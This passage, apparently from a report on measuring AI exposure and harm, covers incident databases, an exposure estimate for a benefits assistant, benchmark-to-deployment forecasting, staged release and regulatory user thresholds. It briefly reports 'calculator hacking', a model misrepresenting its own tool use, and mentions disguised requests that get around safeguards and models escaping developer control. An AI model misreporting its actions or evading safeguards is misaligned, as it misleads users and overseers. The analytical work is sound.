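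Comparing companies' crash rates requires knowing how many miles each has driven as well as how many crashes it has reported. If one company reports 40 crashes over 8 million miles and another reports ten over 1 million, the first has five crashes per million miles and the second has ten. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes, but these reports don't include total miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* adds that the reports can include the same crash more than once, and that some companies learn more than others about what happened.

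California's disengagement reports show that incident counts can be hard to compare even when the miles driven are known. A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over or the automated system gives up control. Companies reported both disengagements and test miles, so readers could calculate a rate per mile. But each company chose its own routes and testing strategy. A company that tested on wide, quiet roads could have a lower rate than one that tested in city traffic, even if its software was worse. California told readers not to use the reports to compare companies.

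The classification framework estimates an industry-wide trend. NHTSA recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. There was no complete public record of mileage, so the researchers used an industry association's totals and Waymo's announcements to estimate 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%.

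Even here, the result depends heavily on the denominator. Another version of the calculation treated the association's cumulative totals as the mileage for single years, which gave 78 million and 156 million miles. With the same crash counts, the rate would have fallen by about 5% instead of 42%. That is still a decrease, but a small further error could turn it into an increase.

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, publishes its miles and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, and were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This newer figure, which follows an earlier study of 7.14 million miles, is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile where they operate,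 and no chatbot company has published equivalent data.

Waymo's crash rate is still hard to compare with that of human drivers. Humans drive on every kind of road in every kind of weather, so an analyst has to construct a human crash rate for the places and conditions in which Waymo drives. Waymo has the best data for this but also an interest in the result. The mix of roads it uses also changes. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides after several cars entered a construction closure, so a rate from earlier driving may not describe the current service.

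Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles of human driving. A service with half the human death rate could easily have three deaths by chance.

An injury rate also leaves out other failures. Atherton's list includes a Waymo car that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and another that entered light-rail tracks in Phoenix. Delaying an ambulance can lead to a death even without a collision. Incident databases help find failures like these, which people didn't think to count when they defined the rate.

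### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Capture–recapture applies the same reasoning to two lists of cases.

Suppose that one database holds 200 incidents of a certain kind, another holds 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 150, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. In general,

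estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. Together the databases contain 290 different incidents, so the estimate implies that they missed 210. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 420 to 580.

Epidemiologists use this method to correct disease rates. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applies it to ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people who were in the American military during the 1991 Gulf War. The correction raised the annual rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those sent to the Gulf, but only from 0.38 to 0.44 among those who were not. The lists had missed a larger share of the cases among those sent, which made service in the Gulf look less risky than it was. But the estimated number of cases in that group ranged from 40 to 53, depending on the statistical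 model.

The simple formula works only if being in one database does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor do not meet this condition, because both depend on the news. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occurred but only 500 reached the news. The first database picks up 40% of those 500 and the second picks up 30%, independently of each other. They then hold 200 and 150 incidents and share 60, as in the example. The formula gives 500, which is the number of incidents that reached the news rather than the number that occurred. If the databases had drawn independently on all 1,000 incidents, they would have shared only about 30.

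Differences in prominence lower the estimate further. A widely reported chatbot scandal will be in both databases, while an incident that got one paragraph in a regional paper may be in neither. The widely reported cases increase the overlap between the databases, which lowers the estimated total.

Mistakes in matching, by contrast, usually raise the estimate. If an analyst fails to recognise ten of the 60 shared incidents, it rises from 500 to 600. Such mistakes are likely. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AIID with AIAAIC, another public database, and found that they had different data structures and slightly different scopes. The OECD's duplicates would also inflate one of the lists. The two kinds of error could cancel out, but the analyst couldn't tell from the result whether they had.

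A better second list would come from outside the news, such as from court records, insurance claims or hospital files. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and open submissions to its monitor, and new legal duties to report serious incidents may eventually provide another source. These sources would help much more than a third collection of news articles, although lawsuits can also lead to news coverage.

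The number of people affected by missing incidents is a separate unknown from the number of incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) makes the same distinction, using several reporting systems to estimate both how many incidents none of them recorded and how many people died in those incidents. AI incidents vary far more in size. The 210 missing incidents affected a few hundred people if they all resemble the voice scam near San Francisco, but millions if even one resembles the failed earthquake alerts.

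A deployer can create an independent second list by checking a random sample of its own cases. Suppose the council with the housing-benefit assistant has received complaints about 60 faulty decisions. It reviews a random tenth of all its decisions and finds 30 faulty ones, six of which had led to complaints. This suggests that there were about 300 faulty decisions in total and that about one in five led to a complaint. If complaints rise to 90 the next month, the council can estimate about 450 faulty decisions, if people are no more likely to complain than before.

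## Building an exposure estimate for a deployment

An organisation can estimate exposure before launch by multiplying a few quantities, most of which it has on file or can get from a sample. Suppose a regional benefits office has 400 caseworkers who decide 90,000 applications a year. The office is much larger than the council with the housing-benefit assistant, but it plans to give its caseworkers a similar assistant, whose drafts they will approve or change.

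### The procedure

1. Name one failure, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a case counts. Here it is a wrongful denial: the assistant drafts a refusal for someone who is entitled to the benefit, and the caseworker approves it.
2. Draw the footprint, as a drone operator does on a map. It contains everyone whose application the assistant helps to decide. The office expects caseworkers to handle 30% of cases without it, so those applicants fall outside.
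3. List the routes to people. A refusal reaches the applicant directly and the rest of the household through the lost income. It may also reach a landlord who goes unpaid, but the office leaves landlords out of this count and says so.
4. Choose a unit and a period. The office counts distinct people over a year.
5. Estimate each factor separately and record where the figure came from.
6. Remove double counting, both of people who apply twice and of households with two applicants.
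7. Give each factor a range and combine the ranges.
8. After launch, replace assumptions with measurements and recalculate.

The record in step 5 matters because a wrong assumption can invalidate the whole estimate. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, bring over methods from nuclear power and aerospace, and they want assessors to write down the evidence and reasoning behind every figure. Where there is no history to draw on, they recommend choosing an order of magnitude, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000", instead of a single number. The office can do better than that for most of its factors:

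| Factor | Estimate | Source | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 90,000 | Case records | – |
| Applications per applicant | 1.25 | Reference numbers | 1.1 |
| Share of cases that use the assistant | 70% | Caseworkers' own forecasts | 1.3 |
| People per household | 2.2 | Sample of application forms | 1.2 |
| Exposed applicants wrongly denied | 0.5% | Trial on 1,000 closed cases | 2.5 |

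Dividing 90,000 applications by 1.25 applications per person gives 72,000 applicants. The assistant handles 70% of them, or 50,400. With 2.2 people per household, the exposed population is 110,880. If 0.5% of the exposed applicants are wrongly denied, that is 252 applicants, whose households include about 554 people.

Each multiplication involves a choice that is easy to miss. The 0.5% is a rate per applicant. If it were a rate per decision, the office would apply it to the 63,000 assisted applications and expect 315 wrongful denials. The figure of 50,400 people also depends on the assumption that someone who applies twice gets the assistant both times or neither time. If a quarter of applicants apply twice and the assistant is assigned at random to each application, about 54,200 people encounter it at least once.

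If 3,000 of the applicants belong to couples who apply separately from the same address, the calculation counts 1,500 households twice, and the office should subtract about 3,300 people. Wrongly denied applicants may also have larger households than average, because large families have complicated applications. If their households average three people, the 252 denials affect 756 people instead of 554.

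### Combining the ranges

The uncertainty factors work as they do in incident monitoring, so a factor of 1.3 means there is a 95% chance that usage is between 54% and 91% of cases.

Multiplying all the factors together would assume that every estimate is wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, some will cancel. Because the quantities multiply, their logarithms add, so the office can combine the factors *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on as it would combine ordinary independent errors, by adding squares:

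combined factor = exp √[(ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² + …]

The exposure factors of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2 combine to 1.40, so the exposed population is between about 79,000 and 155,000 people. Including the factor of 2.5 for the error rate gives 2.65, so the number of people harmed is between about 210 and 1,470. Multiplying all four factors would have given 4.29 and a range from about 130 to 2,380.

The squares also show that better data on the error rate would help most, because it accounts for 88% of the combined uncertainty in the harm estimate. If the office knew the household size exactly, the combined factor would fall only from 2.65 to 2.61.

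This range also assumes that the errors in the usage and error-rate estimates are independent. They may not be if the same enthusiastic caseworkers forecast their own usage and took part in the trial. Enthusiasts may use the assistant more than their colleagues will and check its drafts less, which would make both estimates too high. If the two errors are perfectly correlated, their logarithms add before squaring, and the range for harm widens to about 170 to 1,830 people.

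### One fault, 3,024 denials

So far there have been about five wrongful denials a week, for unrelated reasons. Now suppose the supplier updates the model just before the office's annual recheck of all assisted cases. The new version treats one good month's pay as the applicant's normal income, a mistake similar to Robodebt's averaging. This error affects every applicant with irregular income, or 6% of the total, so 3,024 applicants lose their benefit at once. Their households contain about 6,650 people.

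If a fault like this happens once in twelve years, it adds an average of 252 wrongful denials a year, the same as the scattered errors, so the two risks look identical in a table of annual averages. But the scattered errors would produce between about 220 and 285 denials in nearly every year, while the faulty update would produce 3,024 in one year and none in the other eleven. An appeals team staffed for 252 cases a year would need twelve years to clear those 3,024 denials.

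The range for harm doesn't account for this either. Its upper end is 1,470 people, less than a quarter of the number the update would affect, because the range covers only uncertainty about the average error rate and leaves out the difference between a normal year and a disastrous one. The office should list the correlated failure separately, with its size and, if there is a defensible estimate, its probability. The size is much easier to estimate because the office knows who has irregular income.

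Averages can hide a concentrated failure even without an update. If all 252 wrongful denials fell on people with irregular income, they would affect 8.3% of that group and nobody else. A trial that reported only the overall rate of 0.5% would miss this, so the office should break its results down by type of income, household and language. It should also rerun the same 1,000 cases after every update. About 60 of them would involve irregular income, so it would be hard to overlook an update that made the system refuse everyone in that group.

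### From test scores to expected failures

The office got its error rate from a trial with its own staff and its own cases. Most deployers begin with a test that somebody else designed. The simplest way to get from a test to a deployment is to multiply the failure rate, *p*, by the number of queries, *Q*:

expected failures = *Q* × *p*

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used this formula to compare two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B. When each model answered 90 safety-related prompts three times, they scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, which is nearly a tie. Broadwater then put every prompt to each model 100 times, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on another attempt. The expected number of failures per 100,000 queries depended heavily on what counted as one:

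| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and unclear refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

These figures are failures per 100,000 prompts like those in the test, which covered subjects such as fraud and weapons. A benefits office whose applicants ask about rent would learn almost nothing about its own failure rate from these figures.

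Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial, calls this an approximation and says the method does not model correlated failures. The multiplication works even if failures cluster, because averages add up either way. The range around the average does require independence, as does the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries. If failures cluster, the range is too narrow and the formula overstates the chance of at least one failure.

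Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly reported the share of tests a model passed or failed. They propose multiplying that score by two more terms:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × real-world frequency × severity

How often people make a request can by itself change which failure looks most important. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 85% of benchmark requests for violent or extremist content and 81% of requests for sexual content. But sexual requests were more than seven times as common as violent or extremist ones in WildChat, the public collection of conversations. Multiplying the share of requests not refused by their frequency gives about 12 unrefused sexual requests per 1,000 queries and about one violent or extremist one.

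Yu and colleagues' fullest example estimates what copyright claims would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries. It multiplies the number of queries a year (3.65 million) by the share that are copyright requests disguised to get around the model's safeguards (about 1%), the model's failure rate on those requests (0.6%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2%) and a typical award ($31,591). The product is about $14,000 a year. They round each figure to a power or half-power of ten and get $10,000.

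This estimate is an illustration, and it shows how multiplying terms together can go wrong. Each term has to describe the cases left after the previous one. The 1% covers disguised requests of every kind, and nobody knows what share of them concern copyright, so the estimate could be much too high. The lawsuit rate is the number of new federal copyright cases divided by the number of takedown notices. Rights holders probably sue over the largest infringements, so the chance of a lawsuit and the size of the award are not independent.

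The award is also a middle value on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to a few enormous awards. Expected cost depends on the ordinary average. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average is about 13 times the middle value, which raises the expected cost to roughly $180,000 a year.

In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate the effect of poor chatbot answers on American teenagers who seek mental-health advice. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as great for the OpenAI model, because they assign 59% of the teenagers to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. They also assume that teenagers raise a problem with a chatbot about as often as the problem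 occurs among teenagers generally, which is the same shortcut as multiplying the number of users by a national rate of depression.

To allow for what tests miss, the paper recommends adding a safety margin, as engineers do, and treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. The margin is sensible, but a benchmark rate isn't always a lower bound. Many benchmarks, including OpenAI's self-harm tests, use deliberately difficult prompts and can overstate the failure rate in ordinary use.

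### Failures too rare for a test to find

A small test usually finds no examples of a rare failure, so multiplying its observed failure rate by the number of queries gives an exposure estimate of zero. As a rule of thumb, if *n* tests produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the equivalent figure for 100,000 samples, where a failure that occurs 0.003% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Even that many samples may not be enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously.

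Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They measured the probability that a question would lead to a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it did. A question that the model has refused every time may still have a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows.

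Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many questions have cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the riskiest question in 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of one in 60. In the paper's notation, each probability *p* becomes a score,

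*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

and for the riskiest questions the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use for extremes such as floods.

They tested the method on Claude models with questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous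 mistake because they could persuade a developer to release the model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate with that margin is far more informative than a test with no failures. The main weakness is that the test questions and the later questions came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask, and their largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test.

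Measuring tiny probabilities also takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 20. The method alters the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, samples answers from it and then corrects for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second model by repeatedly shifting the sampling towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

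Both methods require access to the model's internals, so they suit a provider better than a benefits office. But one result from Angell and colleagues matters to any deployer. Rewording harmful requests, without trying to trick the model, sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability went from about one in eight million to 28%. A test that uses one wording per question can therefore be badly wrong about people who phrase things differently, as applicants for benefits do.

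### Predictions from real conversations

A provider that already has users can test a new model on their past conversations instead of inventing test questions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for particular kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad answers as its forecast and checks it against real conversations after release.

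Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the 13 of these cases where OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts also gave a prediction, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

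This is the best evidence so far that anyone can predict a failure rate in deployment. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would be the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption mainly where rates had changed, which is where a forecast is most useful.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most such errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They calculate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences. Even so, a 21-fold error is a reason not to base a release decision on one forecast.

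The method also has a lower limit. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a failure just below that limit could occur almost 13,000 times a day.

Outsiders can run the same simulation with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and their forecasts for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving agents and tools, and WildChat contains hardly any conversations that involve them.

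The benefits office has similar data in its closed cases. It can run the assistant on a random sample of them and have senior staff examine every refusal that contradicts the original decision. This test measures errors in the assistant's drafts, not in the final decisions. If 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrongful refusals and caseworkers catch 15 of them, the test would show a rate of 2%, but only 0.5% of cases would end in a wrongful refusal. The office's trial therefore had staff decide the cases with the assistant's help. But the staff knew they were in a trial, and they may check drafts less carefully on a busy day.

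### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits exposure while the office finds out how often the assistant fails. It can begin in shadow mode, in which the assistant drafts decisions that no caseworker sees. This exposes nobody, but the office can't learn how caseworkers respond to the drafts. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) similarly notes that, for software in general, shadow running can test a system's speed and proposed actions, but testing anything that depends on those actions being carried out requires further assumptions or a limited live release.

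The office then gives the assistant to 20 caseworkers for a month, to 100 for the next month and finally to all 400. If it reviews every assisted decision, it can expect the following:

| Caseworkers | Assisted decisions in the month | Expected wrongful denials | Chance of seeing none | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 260 | 1.3 | 27% | 97% |
| 100 | 1,300 | 6.6 | 0.1% | 88% |
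| 400 | 5,250 | 26 | Almost zero | 59% |

In the first month, about 580 people are exposed instead of 110,880. But the office has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing no wrongful denials that month, even at a true rate that would produce 252 a year, so a clean first month doesn't prove the system is safe. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 will probably go undetected through all three stages.

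A small pilot is much better at finding a correlated failure. If the assistant misreads irregular income from the start, about 16 of the first 260 decisions will be wrong instead of one or two, and the office can stop with 16 applicants to compensate instead of 3,024. This works only if the fault is present during the pilot. If the supplier later sends a faulty update to all 400 caseworkers at once, the earlier stages offer no protection, so updates should also be released in stages.

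Who takes part also affects the result. Volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues, a problem the office can reduce by choosing caseworkers at random. A pilot in March will miss people whose seasonal work ends in September, so to include them the office has to wait or add seasonal cases from its files. Timing also matters for chatbots. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more within a single model's deployment than between models, although changes to the product during that time may explain part of the variation.

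Random assignment also lets the office compare caseworkers who have the assistant with those who don't, who will make some wrongful denials too. If unassisted caseworkers wrongly deny 0.3% of applicants, the assistant is responsible for only about 100 of the 252 wrongful denials. But to distinguish 0.5% from 0.3% reliably, the office would need about 16,000 decisions in each group, or half a year's work with the staff split evenly. The first two stages are far too short to produce that many decisions.

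Switching the assistant off doesn't undo its decisions. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* notes that a rollback has to deal with losses people have already suffered. Here, that means finding the refused applicants, paying what they are owed and perhaps stopping an eviction. The office needs to record from the first day which version of the assistant drafted each decision, because otherwise it would have to reopen every case.

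Many complaints will arrive after a one-month stage ends. The office can estimate unreported errors by applying capture–recapture to complaints and a random review of files, as the council did. If the office uses software to search the files for likely errors, it must correct the count for false alarms and missed cases.

If the logs show after six months that caseworkers use the assistant in 80% of cases instead of 70%, the exposed population rises from 110,880 to 126,720. Usage is now counted rather than forecast, so its uncertainty factor drops out and the range becomes about 103,000 to 156,000 people, with the upper end barely changed. The estimate of harm improves more if the office also reviews 4,800 assisted cases and finds 24 wrongful denials. That confirms the rate of 0.5% and reduces its uncertainty factor from 2.5 to 1.5. The expected number of people wrongfully denied is then about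 630 a year, with a range of 400 to 1,000.

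## When the number of people exposed should decide the safeguards

The benefits office now expects its assistant to reach about 127,000 people a year. It could use that figure only to plan staffing, or it could let the figure decide how strict its safeguards should be. European and Chinese lawmakers already use counts of users in the second way. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Other things being equal, expected harm grows with the number of people exposed.
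2. Stricter safeguards reduce that harm.
3. The cost of safeguards per person falls as the number of people rises.
4. Somebody can measure exposure well enough to decide when the stricter safeguards should begin.

If all four are true, a system that reaches more people should have stricter safeguards.

### Which safeguards depend on scale

Suppose a safeguard costs a fixed amount *F* a year plus *c* for each of *N* people, and reduces each person's expected loss by *b*. It prevents more harm than it costs when

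*N* × *b* > *F* + *N* × *c*

If a safeguard prevents more expected harm per user (*b*) than it costs per user (*c*), it is worth its fixed cost (*F*) once the number of users (*N*) exceeds *F* ÷ (*b* − *c*). For example, an independent audit of a chatbot might cost £500,000 a year, plus 2p per user to act on its findings, and prevent 10p of expected harm per user. It would be worth its cost above 6.25 million users. With 100,000 users, it would cost £502,000 and prevent £10,000 of harm, while with 50 million it would cost £1.5 million and prevent £5 million of harm.

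A regulator can reasonably ask for more than this. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, compare the EU's AI Act with a principle in British safety law, under which an organisation must keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. If "grossly disproportionate" meant costing more than three times the benefit, the chatbot would need its audit once it had about 1.8 million users.

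For a safeguard with no fixed cost, *F* is zero and *N* cancels out. Reviewing a refused application costs about the same per applicant in an office with 500 cases as in one with 90,000, so if it is worthwhile in the large office, it is also worthwhile in the small one. The argument therefore supports headcount thresholds for audits and large testing programmes, but not for human review, appeals or compensation, which should be available even if only one person is exposed.

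Severity can also matter more than the number of people. If the audit prevented an expected loss of £50 per person instead of 10p, it would be worth its cost once about 10,000 people were exposed.

### Laws that count users

The best-known threshold is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing risks, including those to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security. It must also pay for independent audits and give outside researchers access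 to data. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under these duties (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

The count that triggered the designation covers only part of ChatGPT. For search engines, the DSA counts people who enter a query and see the results, so OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure for ChatGPT's search features alone. That figure averaged 185.6 million a month for the six months to September 2026, and OpenAI says it should not be used for any other purpose. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the previous figure of 159.1 million covered only some of ChatGPT's European users.

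It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) quotes the Commission describing ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. A teenager who confides in it about self-harm may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway, but the Commission has not decided whether to do so. If it decides not to, the threshold will have led to safeguards for searches but not for some of the riskiest conversations.

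The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, relies much less on headcounts. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The number of registered end users is another criterion, but the Act sets no figure for it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change these criteria.

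A count of business users is a poor measure of how many people are exposed, since 10,000 hairdressers count the same as 10,000 banks. But it can indicate wide exposure where the DSA's threshold of 45 million European users would not. If a hundred products, each with a million European users, run on the same model, none comes near the threshold, yet a fault in the model could reach up to 100 million people.

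Since the July amendment, the DSA's user threshold also helps determine who enforces the AI Act. The Commission now supervises AI systems under that Act if they qualify as very large platforms or search engines, or form part of one. The amendment gives their "reach" as one reason for this.

China's thresholds are far lower. Its rules for human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover companion chatbots and other products that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or education. A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the same duty applies before launch, after a major technical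 change and when there are risks to national security or the public interest. Even a companion app with 200 users should therefore have had one assessment already.

The Chinese assessment also comes closest to an exposure estimate. It must cover, among other things, the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

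| Rule | Threshold | Who counts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million a month | EU users of a platform or search engine | Risk assessments, audits, data access |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10,000 | Registered business users in the EU | Presumption of high market impact, one ground for extra duties |
| China's rules on human-like AI | 1 million registered or 100,000 a month | Users of one service | Safety assessment and report |

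None of these thresholds includes third parties, such as the benefits office's applicants or the people whose photographs strangers gave to Grok.

### Thresholds for people harmed

Some American laws also set thresholds in numbers of people, but for harm rather than exposure. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

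The number of users doesn't decide whether these laws apply. California's law covers models based on the computing power used to train them and, for the heaviest duties, the developer's revenue. A model with 500 users could therefore be covered. This makes sense for misuse that could harm everyone even if few people have access to the model.

Converting a threshold for harm into one for exposure requires the probability that an exposed person will be harmed. If a fault seriously injures one in a million of the people it reaches, it has to reach more than 50 million people in one incident to pass California's threshold. If it injures one in a thousand, it has to reach more than 50,000. Harm from scattered errors might never pass the threshold, because it applies to single incidents. A chatbot that contributed to one death a week for two years would be linked to more than 100 deaths, even if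 no single incident killed more than one person.

Incident reports could supply the missing data on how many people were exposed, but California doesn't require them to. A developer has to give the state the date of a serious safety incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Adding a rough number of people exposed, with a range, would help investigators distinguish a near miss from a fault that could hardly have hurt anyone.

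### What impact assessments ask about the people affected

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system; the categories of people and groups likely to be affected; the specific harms they face; the human oversight; and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the article.

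The deployer doesn't have to say how many people are in each category. If the benefits office were in the EU, it could write "applicants and their households, especially those with irregular income" and leave out every number from its estimate. But it would have to state how often it used the assistant, which it could give as 63,000 decisions a year. An official who also knew the average household size and the number of applications per person could work out the exposed population. Asking for the estimate directly would add little, since a deployer that has listed the affected groups has already done the harder work.

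The duty has not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendment postponed the rules for this class of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the office launched its assistant in 2027 and did not significantly change its design, it could wait until August 2030 to comply.

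Two human rights methods consider how many people are affected. One is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN endorsed in 2011. They judge the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and how hard it is to put right. An impact can be severe on any one of these grounds. A false face match that puts one man in prison is severe because of its scale, and a leak of ten million people's whereabouts could be severe because of its scope, even if most of them suffer little.

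The Council of Europe's HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI systems, uses measures of scale, scope and reversibility similar to those in the UN principles, and adds the probability of the impact. The UN principles are mainly for companies that must choose which problems to deal with first. With HUDERIA, a team analyses one system, consults affected people and plans how to reduce the risks. Neither sets a universal number of people at which an impact becomes severe. This makes them harder to enforce than the DSA, but it means an assessment can't end just because the number of people is small.

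### Grave harm, rights and concentrated burdens

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in agony under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him immediately only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt it, however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss is comparable with his pain. The case is a problem for the first premise, that harms can be added up. If an AI system costs ten million people 10p each, the total is £1 million, and by simple addition this would count as worse than a fault that made a few families homeless.

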